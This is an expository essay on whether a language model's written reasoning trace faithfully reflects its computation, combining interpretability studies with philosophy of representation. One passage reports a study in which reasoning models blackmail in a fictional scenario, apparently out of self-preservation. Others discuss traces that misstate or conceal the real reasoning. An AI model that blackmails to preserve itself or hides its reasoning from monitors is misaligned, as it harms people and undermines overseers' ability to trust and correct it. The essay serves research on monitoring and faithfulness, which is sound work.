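# Whether a model's written reasoning can be judged a faithful account of its computation

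## Written reasoning and the computation behind it

Many large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write out reasoning before they give an answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a trace. People read traces to find the source of an error or to watch for misconduct by models that act on their own. Both uses assume that the trace is related to how the model reached its answer. Whether the trace accurately describes the model's computation, the numerical process that produces the text, is disputed.

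*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, July 2025) argues that a trace is not by itself an explanation. It illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical model that is asked whether the product of the two smallest prime numbers is greater than their sum. The model's trace has four lines: the two smallest primes are 2 and 3; their product is 6; their sum is 23; 6 is greater than 5, so yes.

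The answer is right, but it does not follow from the lines above it. With 23 as the sum, the comparison should have been between 6 and 23, and the answer should have been no. The number 5 first appears in the line that uses it, so it must have come from something the trace does not record. A reader who took the four lines as an account of how the model reached the answer would be wrong about at least one step, and might reasonably wonder whether the other lines contributed to the answer.

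The example is an illustration, not the output of a named model, and it has several possible explanations. The model may have ignored the 23 and added the 2 and the 3 from the first line. It may have reached the answer "yes" before it wrote anything. Or it may have had the correct sum throughout and written 23 by mistake, putting the two digits side by side. The trace contributed to the answer in the first case but not in the second.

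Real cases of the same kind exist but are uncommon. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) examined five models' solutions to mathematics and science problems. They searched the solutions that reached the right answer for mistakes that were later corrected without comment. In one, GPT-4o was asked how many bananas a man had in his basket, given that he had eaten 70 and had twice as many left. It wrote y = 2 × y, which is wrong unless y is zero, and two steps later wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140 without mentioning the change. For every model and problem set, at most about 2% of correct solutions contained such a correction. Arcuschin and colleagues found them only in problems that the models had probably seen in training, so the models may have recalled the answers from memory.

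In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed one number in a correct trace and let GPT-4 continue from there. It recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number had occurred twice. This favours the idea that the model simply looked back at the earlier text. However, the pattern was weaker when GPT-4 recovered without mentioning the error, as happened in the two-primes example.

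Artificial settings are the best source for a rate of invalid reasoning that does not depend on anyone's judgement of the text. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. On problems harder than any in training, up to 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid reasoning trace. More than half of those traces had correct form and arithmetic but combined the wrong quantities. Puduppully and colleagues note that this does not measure whether a trace is a true record of the computation. An invalid trace could accurately report an invalid computation that happened to reach the right number.

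### How a model produces a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same while the model is in use. To produce one token, the model carries out a forward pass. It converts each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers according to the weights. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities. The intermediate numbers are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with the text being processed.

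The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs another forward pass on the longer text. The trace grows in this way token by token, and so does the answer after it. *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) has a convenient notation for this. Let x be the prompt, h the trace, and ε the seed that fixes the random draws. The final output is then

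z = f(x, h, ε).

The question x remains available while the model writes its answer, and later forward passes can draw on activations from earlier tokens. In the two-primes example, the 5 could therefore have come from the first line of the trace, from the question, or from a sum carried in the activations while the model was writing 23. The procedure allows the answer to depend on the written steps but does not require it to.

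A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write long reasoning traces before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, these traces usually run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Most of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that successful attempts become more likely. Puduppully and colleagues point out that in the prominent published recipes, success mainly means a correct final answer. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, depended on the answer and the format of the output, not directly on the content of the reasoning.

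Training of this kind favours traces that help the model reach a correct answer. A trace might help because it describes the steps the model actually takes, but an inaccurate trace that helped just as much would receive the same reward. Anthropic, which makes Claude, similarly concluded in a 2025 report on experiments with hints planted in questions that there is no specific reason why a trace must reflect the true process.

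### Faithful and plausible accounts

The standard vocabulary for this problem predates reasoning models. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which discusses explanations of language-processing systems in general, criticizes researchers in the field for conflating plausibility with faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Their second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), makes explicit that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct.

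Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, uses the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 as a sample problem. The sample trace applies Euclid's method of repeated division: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the answer is 21. If a conventional ten-line program used this method and printed each division as it performed it, the printout would be both faithful and plausible.

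Suppose a lender's program rejects every application whose reference number ends in 7 and prints that rule as the reason. The printed reason is a faithful account of how the program decided, even though no applicant would find it convincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate unfaithful explanations, both plausible and implausible, with a deliberately bad system that highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a model. The system highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Both kinds of highlight are unfaithful, although the words look sensible and the punctuation looks absurd. People would still do better work with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would show them when to trust the model. Neither plausibility nor usefulness therefore proves that an explanation is faithful.

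Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst of the four. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual basis for the prediction.

When a language model writes out the three divisions that find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, its text may match the program's printout exactly, which makes the two equally plausible. The printout is faithful because of how the program works, and the model's text must be faithful for the same kind of reason. Rereading the text cannot settle whether it is, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. They reason that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation.

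Researchers use "faithful" in different ways. Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if its steps are also sound, so the line 2 + 3 = 23 counts against the trace regardless of what the model computed. This requirement seems a mistake here. If a model makes an error in a calculation, a faithful account will include the error, and someone looking for its source wants that account. "Faithful" is more useful if it means that the text matches the process, and soundness is judged separately.

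Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the process it explains, so it must leave something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found. I think a claim of faithfulness therefore needs to state its level of detail. A trace might match the computation's intermediate results, such as 6 for a product and 5 for a sum, but give no information about individual activations.

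### Three obstacles to inspection

The obvious way to judge whether a model's written reasoning is faithful would be to compare it with the computation. Researchers who say that the computation "cannot be inspected directly" may mean that they have no access to it, that they have no description of it, or that they can see only what happened and not the alternatives.

Most users lack the access they would need to judge whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. They have neither the weights of the leading commercial models nor the raw reasoning trace. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and its recent models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning but offers a summary on request, and Google provides what it calls thought summaries. A user who doubts a summary has to consider both whether it matches the trace and whether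 the trace matches the computation.

Better access removes this obstacle. Staff at the companies can have the weights and the raw traces, and so can anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that developers who run the company's open-weight gpt-oss models can get the raw trace, which its hosted models do not provide.

Someone who could see all of a model's activations would still lack a description of what it computed. For example, if a model has 60 layers and each passes on 8,000 numbers per token, a trace of 10,000 tokens involves 4.8 billion activations, not counting those inside the layers. None of them is labeled with a meaning such as "the sum is 5". Similarly, a complete record of the voltages in a processor would include everything that happened, but nothing in it would be labeled as sorting names.

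Written reasoning may also be unfaithful because the computation may not have the form of a list of steps. According to Barez and colleagues, a model faced with 24 ÷ 3 may recall the result as a fact, recognise it from the multiplication table for 8 and carry out the division, all in parallel. A single line of text would report at most one of these. They concede that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models. However, *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) still calls it unclear how traces relate to the computations that produce answers, and notes that descriptions at the level of algorithms are arguably missing for most current benchmarks. Even with better access to a model, researchers would still have to work out how to describe its computation, and for some answers there may be no accurate description in terms of a few steps and reasons.

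The lack of alternatives is a different kind of limitation. Saying that a model answered yes *because* 6 is greater than 5 implies that it would have answered differently if the sum had been larger than the product. Even a complete record of one run contains only what happened, not what would have happened otherwise. The trace is also just one of many that the same prompt could have produced, since each token was drawn at random.

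In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. They collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Many of the traces included statements that the model's survival came first, so a reader who saw only one of them might take self-preservation to be the motive. For each sentence, the researchers had the model continue from that point 100 times and compared the outcomes of continuations with and without the sentence's content. Removing statements about survival made almost no difference to how often blackmail followed. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

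Access to the model helps a great deal because a program, unlike a person, can be restarted from the same point any number of times, even with an altered trace. In *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, Alona Fyshe writes that a restarted model cannot distinguish an altered trace from its own reasoning. It is true that the model keeps no separate record of what it wrote, but text it would have been unlikely to produce can still affect what it does next. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the effect was usually close to zero, while sentences of similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects. An investigator who replaced 23 with another number and saw no change would therefore have to ask whether the original line played no part in the computation or the replacement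 was merely out of place. Even with unlimited reruns, the investigator must still choose alternatives that make a fair comparison.

Even with the weights, the raw trace and any number of reruns, two questions would remain. The first is what it would mean for the trace to match the computation. The two-primes trace has four lines and the computation behind it has millions of numbers, so an answer must specify which parts of each correspond and what must agree between them. The second is how to show that they match. The reader's conviction can't show this, because it measures plausibility. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets a minimum condition, that a check must be able to refute the explanation it is checking, so answering the second question requires finding a check that could refute a trace.

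## What makes a representation accurate

People learn about things by studying maps, diagrams and scientific models of them, even though these representations differ in obvious ways from what they stand for. Philosophers of science who try to explain this have often failed to separate the question of what makes S a representation of a target T from the question of what makes that representation accurate.

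Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation* (2022), distinguish representing something from representing it accurately. In their example, a shipbuilder must choose an engine for an ocean liner without plans or measurements of the hull, and uses an empty barrel as a model of the ship. The shipbuilder later finds that the ship has a quite different shape. The barrel was still a model of the ship, but an inaccurate one.

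People can judge a representation's accuracy only once they have settled what it represents. Suárez's *Scientific Representation* (2010) illustrates this with a line drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge in Edinburgh. As a drawing of the bridge, it is quite accurate about how the steel cantilevers relate to each other but grossly inaccurate about the shape of the river basin. If it represented the forces on a telegraph line instead, its accuracy might be very different.

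Written reasoning can also be read as representing more than one thing. Suppose a language model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes three steps: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. The steps are correct as arithmetic, but they may not describe how the model reached 408. Checking the arithmetic doesn't show whether they do.

### Why a label is not enough

Any account of what makes S represent T must explain how people can learn about T by reasoning about S. The philosopher Chris Swoyer named this surrogative reasoning in 1991. The word "atom" refers to atoms, but Nguyen and Frigg point out that nobody could learn anything about atoms by investigating the word.

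An account of representation must also allow for misrepresentation. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, with electrons inside a ball of positive charge, is wrong about atoms but is still a model of them. Finally, representation has a direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) gives the example of a photograph that represents the cracks in an aeroplane's wing, but the wing does not represent the photograph.

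On the simplest account, one thing represents another whenever someone decides that it does. Callender and Cohen defend a view of this kind in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation* (2006). They say that the salt shaker on a dinner table can represent Madagascar if the person using it stipulates that it does. A guest asked to name a favourite land mass can then point to the shaker, and anyone who knows of the stipulation will understand. Callender and Cohen think that scientific models come to represent things in the same way, and that the hard philosophical problem is how thoughts represent anything.

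Stipulation gives representation a direction, but it doesn't explain surrogative reasoning, which is learning about a thing by examining what represents it. If we stipulate that a salt shaker represents Madagascar, we still can't learn the island's size, climate or position by examining the shaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible repair, in which the shaker stands to the right of a pepper mill and a diner infers that Madagascar lies east of Mozambique. The inference works, but it relies on two conventions that weren't in the original stipulation, that the pepper mill stands for Mozambique and that right stands for east.

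Callender and Cohen reply that usefulness is a practical matter and has no bearing on whether one thing represents another. Even if they are right about the word "represent", a person who reads a trace to find the source of an error needs a useful representation. A developer who labels a block of text "thinking" has stipulated what the text stands for, but a reader cannot use that label to work out what to infer from any particular line or whether to believe it.

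### Contessa's definition

Contessa argues in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* (2007) that stipulating what something denotes is not enough to let people use it to reason about the thing denoted. They also need an interpretation of it. The London Underground logo and the Underground map both denote the railway network, but only the map helps a traveller get from Holborn to Finsbury Park, because the traveller takes its circles and tabs to stand for stations and the coloured lines between them to stand for train services.

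An interpretation supplies rules of inference. One rule, about objects, is that a station is on the network if and only if its circle or tab is on the map. The map has a circle for Holborn and nothing for Louvre Rivoli, so the traveller may infer that London has a Holborn station and no Louvre Rivoli station. Another rule, about relations, is that a direct train runs between two stations if and only if a coloured line joins them. A coloured line joins Holborn to Bethnal Green but not to Highbury & Islington, so the traveller may infer that Holborn has a direct train to the first but not the second.

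Contessa calls an inference valid if it follows these rules, and sound if it is valid and its conclusion is true of the target. A representation is completely faithful if all the valid inferences from it are sound, partially faithful if only some are, and completely unfaithful if none are.

An inference from a map can be valid without being sound. A 1930s map of the London Underground has no line from Euston to Oxford Circus, so a traveller who follows the map's rules will infer that no direct train connects them. That inference is valid, but it is no longer sound, because Victoria Line trains now run between the two stations. The old map is therefore a partially faithful representation of today's network. An experienced traveller can still use it, knowing that a line on the map is better evidence than the absence of one.

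The map does not show distances to scale, so a visitor who measured the gaps between stations with a ruler would draw many false conclusions about how far apart the stations are. The visitor has added a rule that gaps on the map represent distances, and under that rule the map is wrong about them. The standard interpretation has no rule about distance, and Contessa places the spatial relations among stations outside the map's scope. Under this interpretation, the map is right about connections and does not represent distances at all.

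Reasoning traces have no standard interpretation. One reader may take "17 × 4 = 68" to mean that the model multiplied 17 by 4, while another may take it to mean only that the model arrived at 68 somehow and used it. They could agree on every fact about the computation and still disagree about whether the trace is faithful.

In the example from Barez and colleagues, where the trace gave the sum of 2 and 3 as 23, a reader would naturally infer that the model compared 6 with 23. That inference is false under all three explanations considered earlier. The inference that the model identified 2 and 3 as the smallest primes may still be true. The trace would then be partially faithful, although Contessa's definition includes no rule for how much each false conclusion should count.

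A representation can get an important conclusion right by luck without being faithful. In *Scientific Models and Representation* (2010), Contessa imagines predicting a toboggan's speed from a theory on which speed depends on colour. Contessa denies that a lucky correct prediction would make the model faithful, and wants a match systematic enough to hold under other circumstances too. The colour theory would fail that test if the toboggan were repainted, because it would predict a change in speed that didn't happen. Likewise, a trace that ends in the right answer has passed only one test of faithfulness, which is fairly easy.

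### Similarity and shared structure

Contessa's definition of accuracy does not explain why conclusions about a representation should also be true of its target. The traditional explanation is that the two are similar. Chakravartty argues in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation* (2009) that without some similarity between them, successful inference from one to the other would be a kind of miracle.

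Chakravartty defines two things as similar if and only if they share some properties. This covers approximate likeness, since two planets of slightly different mass share the property of having a mass within a given range. It also makes any two things similar, because they always share some property. The philosopher Ronald Giere therefore required the user of a model to specify in which respects it is similar to its target, and to what degree.

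A paragraph of English can be similar to a model's computation in its content, even though it looks nothing like several billion activations. Chakravartty makes the same point about equations. Chalk marks on a blackboard look nothing like a particle, but the trajectories they describe may share features with the particle's behaviour. For a trace, this means comparing the steps the text describes with what happened in the model, and the relations among the steps are the natural place to start.

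Structural accounts make this comparison exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following logic, defines a structure as a set of objects U with one or more relations R on them. Suppose a second structure has objects U′ and a corresponding relation R′, and a rule f assigns each object in U an object in U′.

The rule f is an isomorphism if it pairs the objects one to one with none left over on either side, and if for all a and b in U

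R(a, b) if and only if R′(f(a), f(b)).

A homomorphism requires less. It may assign the same object in U′ to several objects in U, and it may leave some objects in U′ unused. The condition on relations runs in one direction only:

if R(a, b), then R′(f(a), f(b)).

Partial isomorphism applies when it is unsettled whether some relations hold. In *A Model-Theoretic Account of Representation*, French (2003) divides the pairs of objects in each structure into those for which the relation holds, those for which it does not hold, and those for which it is undefined. A partial isomorphism matches the objects of the two structures one to one, so that the relation holds for a pair in one structure exactly when it holds for the matching pair in the other, and likewise for pairs for which it does not hold. Undefined pairs must therefore match undefined pairs. If no pairs are undefined, the partial isomorphism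 is an ordinary isomorphism.

The standard illustration is a model of a gas as a collection of billiard balls, an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* takes from French and James Ladyman. The balls' velocities represent the velocities of the gas atoms, but the balls' colours represent nothing. Scientists do not yet know whether some of the balls' other features correspond to anything in the atoms.

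### A worked case

The multiplication trace is small enough to check completely. Its objects are the three results, 340, 68 and 408, and its relation is "feeds into". According to the text, 340 and 68 both feed into 408, and there are no other links. The corresponding objects in the computation are three events, in each of which the model arrives at one of the numbers. The obvious pairing matches each written number with its event.

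Three runs could all print the same text. In run A, the model does what it wrote. In run B, it multiplies 17 by 20 to get 340, divides 340 by 5 to get 68, and adds the two. In run C, it recalls 408, works out 340, and subtracts to get 68. The three results, 340, 68 and 408, give six ordered pairs to check.

| Does the first feed into the second? | Trace | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
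| 340 → 68 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 68 → 340 | no | no | no | no |
| 340 → 408 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 408 → 340 | no | no | no | no |
| 68 → 408 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 408 → 68 | no | no | no | yes |

Run A matches the trace on all six pairs, so the pairing is an isomorphism. In run B, both written connections are real, but the computation has another that the trace omits. The pairing is therefore a homomorphism from the trace to the computation, but not an isomorphism. In run C, neither written connection exists, so the pairing is not even a homomorphism.

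A homomorphism from the trace to the computation rules out invented connections but allows omitted ones. A homomorphism from the computation to the trace, which Run B lacks, requires every real connection to appear in the text, so someone who worries that a model is concealing part of its reasoning would want this one instead.

Run B also shows that a trace and a computation are partially isomorphic only if the same pairs are undefined in both. Suppose an investigator reads the trace as leaving open whether 68 came from 340, and has not yet tested this in the computation. That pair is then undefined in both structures, and they are partially isomorphic. If a test later reveals the connection, the pair becomes defined for the computation but remains undefined for the trace, so the partial isomorphism no longer holds.

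Whether the trace matches run C depends on which written results one pairs with which events. In both, two results feed into a third, so the two structures are isomorphic if one pairs the written 68 with the event that produced 408, and the written 408 with the event that produced 68. No reader would interpret the trace that way. Contessa therefore asks for an "intended" isomorphism, one that follows the user's interpretation, because structural matches of some kind are easy to find.

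### Two objections to resemblance

Nelson Goodman, writing mainly about art, objected that resemblance has the wrong logical properties to be representation. If A resembles B, then B resembles A, and everything resembles itself. Representation doesn't generally have these properties. Suárez notes that the drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge represents the bridge, but the bridge doesn't represent the drawing. The objection applies equally to isomorphism, which is also symmetric.

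Some structuralists reply by replacing isomorphism with homomorphism. This helps with direction. In run B, for example, the trace maps homomorphically onto the computation but not the other way round. It doesn't help with the rest of Goodman's objection, because every structure is still homomorphic to itself. French replies instead that scientists model a thing *as* something, for instance a gas as a system of billiard balls.

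The second objection is that a representation can contain errors. It is one of several arguments in Suárez (2003), also titled *Scientific Representation*, that representation cannot consist in either similarity or isomorphism. An isomorphism has to match exactly, so a model that gets one relation wrong is not isomorphic to its target. If representation were isomorphism, that model would not represent its target at all. Run B, for example, has three connections and the trace has two, so they are not isomorphic. By this standard, the trace would not be even a flawed account of run B. That can't be right, since a reader who relied on the trace would be misled about where 68 came from.

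Partial isomorphism answers this objection for a model that leaves a relation open, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear how it would accommodate a model that distorts its target. On a more successful version, S represents T if someone uses S to represent T by hypothesizing that their structures are isomorphic. The user's intention supplies the direction that Goodman found missing, and misrepresentation is possible because the hypothesis can be false.

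This reply gives up the original ambition of structuralism. The user's intention now makes S represent T, and the isomorphism has become a standard of accuracy. That seems to be the right role for it in the case of written reasoning, because people who disagree about traces mostly agree on what the text is supposed to be an account of, and a structural standard specifies what would make the account correct.

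Suárez also argued that some works cannot be isomorphic to what they represent. Picasso's *Guernica* represents both the suffering of a town's inhabitants and the threat of fascism, and no one-to-one pairing could match the canvas with both. French replied by drawing on the philosopher Malcolm Budd, who held that a picture matches its subject only at a certain level of detail. Viewers of a black-and-white drawing do not conclude that its subject has no colour. Likewise, a trace that mentions no activations does not misrepresent the computation as having none.

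A remaining difficulty is that a given isomorphism or homomorphism either holds or doesn't, while accuracy comes in degrees and depends partly on what the user needs. Contessa suggests that the stronger the structural match between a representation and its target, the more faithful the representation is. On this view, the trace would be most faithful in run A, less faithful in run B, and least faithful in run C, which seems correct.

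### Three uses of "faithful"

Mathematicians use "faithful" in another sense. In algebra, a representation of a set of operations is faithful if it gives each operation a different representative. For example, the numbers 1, −1, 1 and −1 can represent the turns of a square through 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Multiplying the numbers matches combining the turns, as when two quarter turns make a half turn and −1 × −1 = 1. This representation contains no error, but it is unfaithful because it gives the half turn and no turn the same number, 1, and so loses the distinction between them.

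Contessa and some other philosophers of science call a representation faithful if the conclusions drawn from it are true. Researchers who study language models generally follow Jacovi and Goldberg, who call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the output.

A trace can be faithful in one of these senses and not in another. Runs A, B and C produce identical text from different computations, so the text does not distinguish them and is unfaithful in the mathematical sense. This is true even for run A, whose text a philosopher and a language-model researcher would both call faithful. For the reverse case, suppose a model writes "17 × 4 = 68" only when it has divided 340 by 5, and "340 ÷ 5 = 68" only when it has multiplied 17 by 4. The text is faithful in the mathematical sense because it distinguishes the two computations. An investigator who knew the code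 could tell which one had occurred, but anyone who read the text as ordinary arithmetic would be wrong every time about what the model had computed.

The other two senses can also conflict. Suppose someone reads the trace from run C and infers only that the model arrived at the numbers 340, 68 and 408. These conclusions are all true, so under this interpretation the trace is completely faithful by Contessa's definition. A researcher who wants to know how the model reached 408 would call the trace unfaithful, because the model recalled that number instead of getting it by adding.

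Stating the researcher's interpretation resolves the conflict. If a written addition stands for an addition that the model used to reach its answer, then it is valid to infer from "340 + 68 = 408" that the model used that addition, but in run C this conclusion is false. The language-model sense is in effect a special case of Contessa's, in which the target is the process that produced the answer and the interpretation fixes the level of detail. That level can change whether the written reasoning counts as faithful. In run B, the written addition is true of the computation, but a reader who also takes "17 × 4 = 68" to report a multiplication will draw a false conclusion.

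## Why matching structure is not enough

In the multiplication example, "feeds into" had a definite meaning, and the table recorded whether it held between each pair of internal events. If an investigator could instead choose any relation among those events, they could always find one that gave a perfect match. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 as an objection to Bertrand Russell's theory of what people can know about the physical world.

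### Newman's objection

Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people perceive only their own experiences and infer the physical causes behind them. He thought these inferences reveal the structure of the physical world but not its qualities. Someone who hears notes of different pitch can infer that the causes form a series in a corresponding order, but not what the causes are like in themselves.

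Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, argues that knowledge of this kind amounts to almost nothing:

1. On Russell's view, we know that some relation R gives the unperceived events of the world a certain structure W, and we know nothing else about R.
2. Russell's definition of a relation is so broad that any list of pairs of things counts as one.
3. Any collection of things therefore has some relation that gives it any structure you like, provided the collection has the right number of members.
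4. So when we learn that R exists, we learn only how many things there are.

The same construction works on a trace. Suppose a dozen eggs cost $3, and someone asks a model for the price of five eggs in a 10-cent bag. The trace has three steps: (a) one egg costs 25 cents; (b) five eggs cost 125 cents; (c) with the bag, the total is 135 cents. Step (b) uses the result of (a), and step (c) uses the result of (b).

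Suppose also that the model internally arrives at 25 in event 1, 125 in event 2 and 135 in event 3. The problem was in its training data, and it recalls each number separately, so none of the events influences another. Let R be the relation that holds from event 1 to event 2, from event 2 to event 3, and between no other pair. If a, b and c are paired with events 1, 2 and 3, R agrees with "feeds into" on all six ordered pairs, so the pairing is an isomorphism.

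This match is perfect, but it is worthless as evidence because the investigator copied R from the links in the trace. If a and b had each fed into c instead, the investigator could have copied those links. Three events form six ordered pairs, each linked or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, and the same three events can match all of them.

An obvious reply is that R is not a real relation. Newman considers this reply and calls a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. In his example, one of four events is named with a Roman letter and the others with Greek letters. A relation defined only by listing the pairs that link the Roman-lettered event to each of the others is fictitious, but "has a name from a different alphabet" links the same pairs and is not fictitious.

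The egg problem has a less contrived version. Suppose the three events occur in the model's tenth, eleventh and twelfth layers. "Occurs one layer before" then links the same pairs as R. This relation is real, but it's the wrong one, because the model can compute 25 one layer before it computes 125 without using the 25 to get 125.

Russell's defenders could limit the theory to important relations, but Newman saw no way to rank relations by importance when all we know about them is which things they link. He concluded that Russell had to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation between unperceived events, such as being next to each other in space and time. In *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, Lutz (2017) distinguishes two readings of Russell. Our knowledge is trivial if we know only that some suitable relations exist, but far from trivial if we know the structure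 that the relations between objects actually have.

Someone who studies a language model is in a better position than Russell's perceiver because they can specify which relation they mean and test for it. They can say, for instance, that one event influences another if changing the first would change the second, and then change the first to see what happens. By that standard, none of the three events in the egg problem influences another, so their structure no longer matches the trace.

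### Rocks, walls and computation

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a construction similar to Newman's, but with states instead of relations, to argue against the theory that to have a mind is to run the right program. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and replies to it.

A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven minutes, a rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. We can call its conditions during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A-like", and its conditions during the other three "B-like". The rock then alternates between A-like and B-like conditions just as the machine alternates between A and B.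 The same method works for any rock and any finite-state automaton, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system implements every such automaton. John Searle argued similarly, but in less detail, that his wall could be running the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation.

Chalmers objects that Putnam matched only what happened. For the rock to implement the machine, an A-like condition must reliably lead to a B-like one, but in slightly different surroundings the rock might have done something else. The machine may also have rules for states that it never reaches in a given run. If C leads to D, then the rock must have a C-like condition that would lead to a D-like one, and Putnam's construction provides neither. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "A-like" is an unnatural way to group the rock's conditions, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective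 line between natural and unnatural states.

Chalmers shows that this requirement is still too weak. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which goes through a series of conditions whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. For any automaton that takes no input, the dial's actual position can stand for the run that took place, and its other positions for runs from states the automaton never reached. Every required statement about what the rock would have done is then true.

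Automata that respond to inputs are harder to fake, but a simple device can still meet the conditions for implementing one. Chalmers describes a machine that works out whether a number is prime and outputs zero either way. A device that always outputs zero would meet all the conditions for implementing this machine if it also had a dial and a record of its inputs. The dispute about written reasoning is similar, because a model's output doesn't show whether it performed a certain calculation, and a mapping can make it look as though it did.

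Chalmers divides the machine's state into components and requires each one to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. The rules must hold for every combination of components, including combinations that never occur. A false implementation is still possible in principle, but each part would have to keep a record of all the others. With three parts, the records would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. Chalmers thinks a perfect definition would exclude even this system, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule.

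He also worries that requiring separate physical regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers can move a stored value from place to place. Neural networks pose a similar difficulty. Geiger, Harding and Icard write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that these networks tend to encode information in shared and overlapping ways, so investigators have to allow more complicated mappings. But if there is no limit on the mapping, the triviality problem returns, as Sutter and colleagues proved for neural networks in 2025.

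*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the states of a single run of a program. If this is right, even a rock can match one run. What a system would have done in other circumstances may be irrelevant to Bishop's subject, which is whether a computer could have mental states. But it is relevant to written reasoning, because someone who says that the model got 125 from 25 is saying, at least roughly, that a different price per egg would have led to a different total.

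### What a real match requires

These constructions succeed either because someone chooses the relation or mapping to produce a match, or because the match has to cover only what actually happened. An investigator can rule out both possibilities.

Investigators should fix the relation before they look at the internal events. R fails in the egg problem because it was copied from the trace. A better candidate comes from the ordinary meaning of the text. A reader who sees "so five eggs cost 125 cents" takes the 25 to have contributed to the 125. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* defends a related principle, that other things being equal, a structure found by observation outranks any relation that someone later constructs from it. Newman's alphabet relation ranks lower because he needed a known structure to name the events. But an investigator can also fix a bad relation in advance.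 Someone who set out to look for "occurs one layer before" would find that it matched the trace perfectly.

An investigator also has to fix the pairing of steps with events before the test. In the egg problem, the pairing follows from content, so the step about 25 cents goes with the event in which the model arrives at 25. Fixing the pairing doesn't exclude R, since the investigator can define a suitable relation for any pairing, but it matters when the relation is already fixed. Suppose the investigator searches 1,000 internal events for three in which the first influences the second and the second influences the third. There are 1,000 × 999 × 998 ways to pair events with a, b and c, nearly a billion, so the search will probably find such a chain regardless of how the model solved the egg problem.

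Fixing a mapping in advance makes the evidence for it more reliable. A mapping found by searching may still be correct, because whether one event influences another doesn't depend on when an investigator wrote down the hypothesis. But it then needs to be tested on cases that weren't used in the search.

A real match must also hold in circumstances that did not occur, and the layer relation fails this test. Suppose an investigator changes event 1 so that the model arrives at 30 instead of 25. If the steps feed into each other as written, events 2 and 3 should become 150 and 160. In the model that recalled its numbers, they remain 125 and 135. A real match must also meet Chalmers's demand for separate parts. If the model had recalled the whole solution as one item, and the investigator had read all three numbers off the same activations, nobody could change the 25 alone, so the three written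 steps would correspond to a single event.

Finally, the match should extend to new cases. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. One hypothesis is that the child compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results. If so, a child who can tell up from down should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the hypothesis was wrong, or true only within a limited domain. Geiger and colleagues warn that in neural network research, too, a powerful search may find a mapping that holds only for the inputs used to find it.

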